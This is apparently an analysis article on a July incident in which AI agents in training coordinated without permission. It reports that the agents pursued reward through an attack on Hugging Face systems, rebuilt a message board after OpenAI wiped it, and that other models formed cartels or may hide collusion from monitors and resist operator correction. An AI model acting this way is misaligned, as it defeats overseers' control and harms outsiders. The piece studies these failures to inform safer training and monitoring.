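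Training may also have encouraged agents to help each other. In its account of the months before the attack, OpenAI reports that in May an agent in training needed a file it could not reach and left a note asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and began to write their own. The research model was trained while this unintended message board existed. If runs in which agents helped each other earned more reward, training would have strengthened the habit in every later copy, including copies that gained nothing by it. Individual sacrifice would then be unsurprising, because selection would have acted on the model as a whole. It is not known whether helpful runs did earn more reward. OpenAI wiped the message board on July 6 without recognising its importance, but the habit persisted, and agents had built new boards by July 8.

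The most plausible explanation is a combination in which reward-seeking set the goal, while training in teamwork, and perhaps the earlier message board, made agents ready to pursue it as a group. But training in teamwork at one company cannot fully explain unsanctioned coordination. Anderson recounts that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated without permission during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, though he considers that incident less serious. He thinks Anthropic probably trains its models in a similar way, but this is not confirmed.

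The evidence on motives also depends on a model's reading of the transcripts, a weakness that better statistics would not remove. Wijk and colleagues had six days to study more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. The researchers found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it misled them. Their investigation did not cover what in training may have caused the behaviour in the incident.

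### Training for teamwork or for toughness

A developer that wants to prevent another such incident might train agents to ignore their peers. Anderson warns that this could replace one problem with another, because qualities that prevent one of collusion, conflict and miscoordination can make the others more likely.

Training agents only to cooperate can make them abandon their own task for one that a group gives them. It may also reward short, efficient messages that people find hard to read. If training rewards each agent for its share of a joint result, an agent can gain by claiming credit, free-riding or hiding its work so that others cannot copy it. Competitive training prepares agents for opponents that try to exploit them, but it can also teach them to exploit others. An agent that has learned to resist all outside pressure may also resist correction by its operator.

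In the experiment with three clashing translation tasks, the agents fought because they were too attached to their own tasks. An agent that readily gave up its task when others asked would have avoided that fight, but at Hugging Face the same readiness made the group stronger.

The trade-off between conflict and collusion is imperfect, because agents that are tough on each other can still collude against customers. Opus 4.7 was trained against adversarial agents but still formed cartels in Vending-Bench Arena. In the pricing example, changing how much the sellers care about each other only changes how they reach the high price, whereas a modest concern for customers removes their reason to want it.

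This suggests that developers should train and test how agents treat people outside the group separately from how well they work together. A test could give a team a goal it can reach only by harming an outsider, then record whether its members refuse and whether they tell anyone. The agent that recognised the attack on Hugging Face as malicious would have passed the refusal part of this test but failed the reporting part.

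Penalising bad behaviour when a monitoring model detects it is a less reliable solution. Anderson points out that if collusion still earns a high reward, agents may learn to hide it or to collude with the monitor. He recommends that monitors run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family, because copies of the same model are likely to fail together.

He also expects groups that form without permission to become more ambitious over time. Agents with large goals have more reason to recruit help, and the groups that survive attempts to remove them will tend to be the most persistent. The July incident supports only part of this. The agents sought each other out when they were stuck, and they rebuilt their message board. But even with access to another company's systems, they still aimed only to pass their tests.
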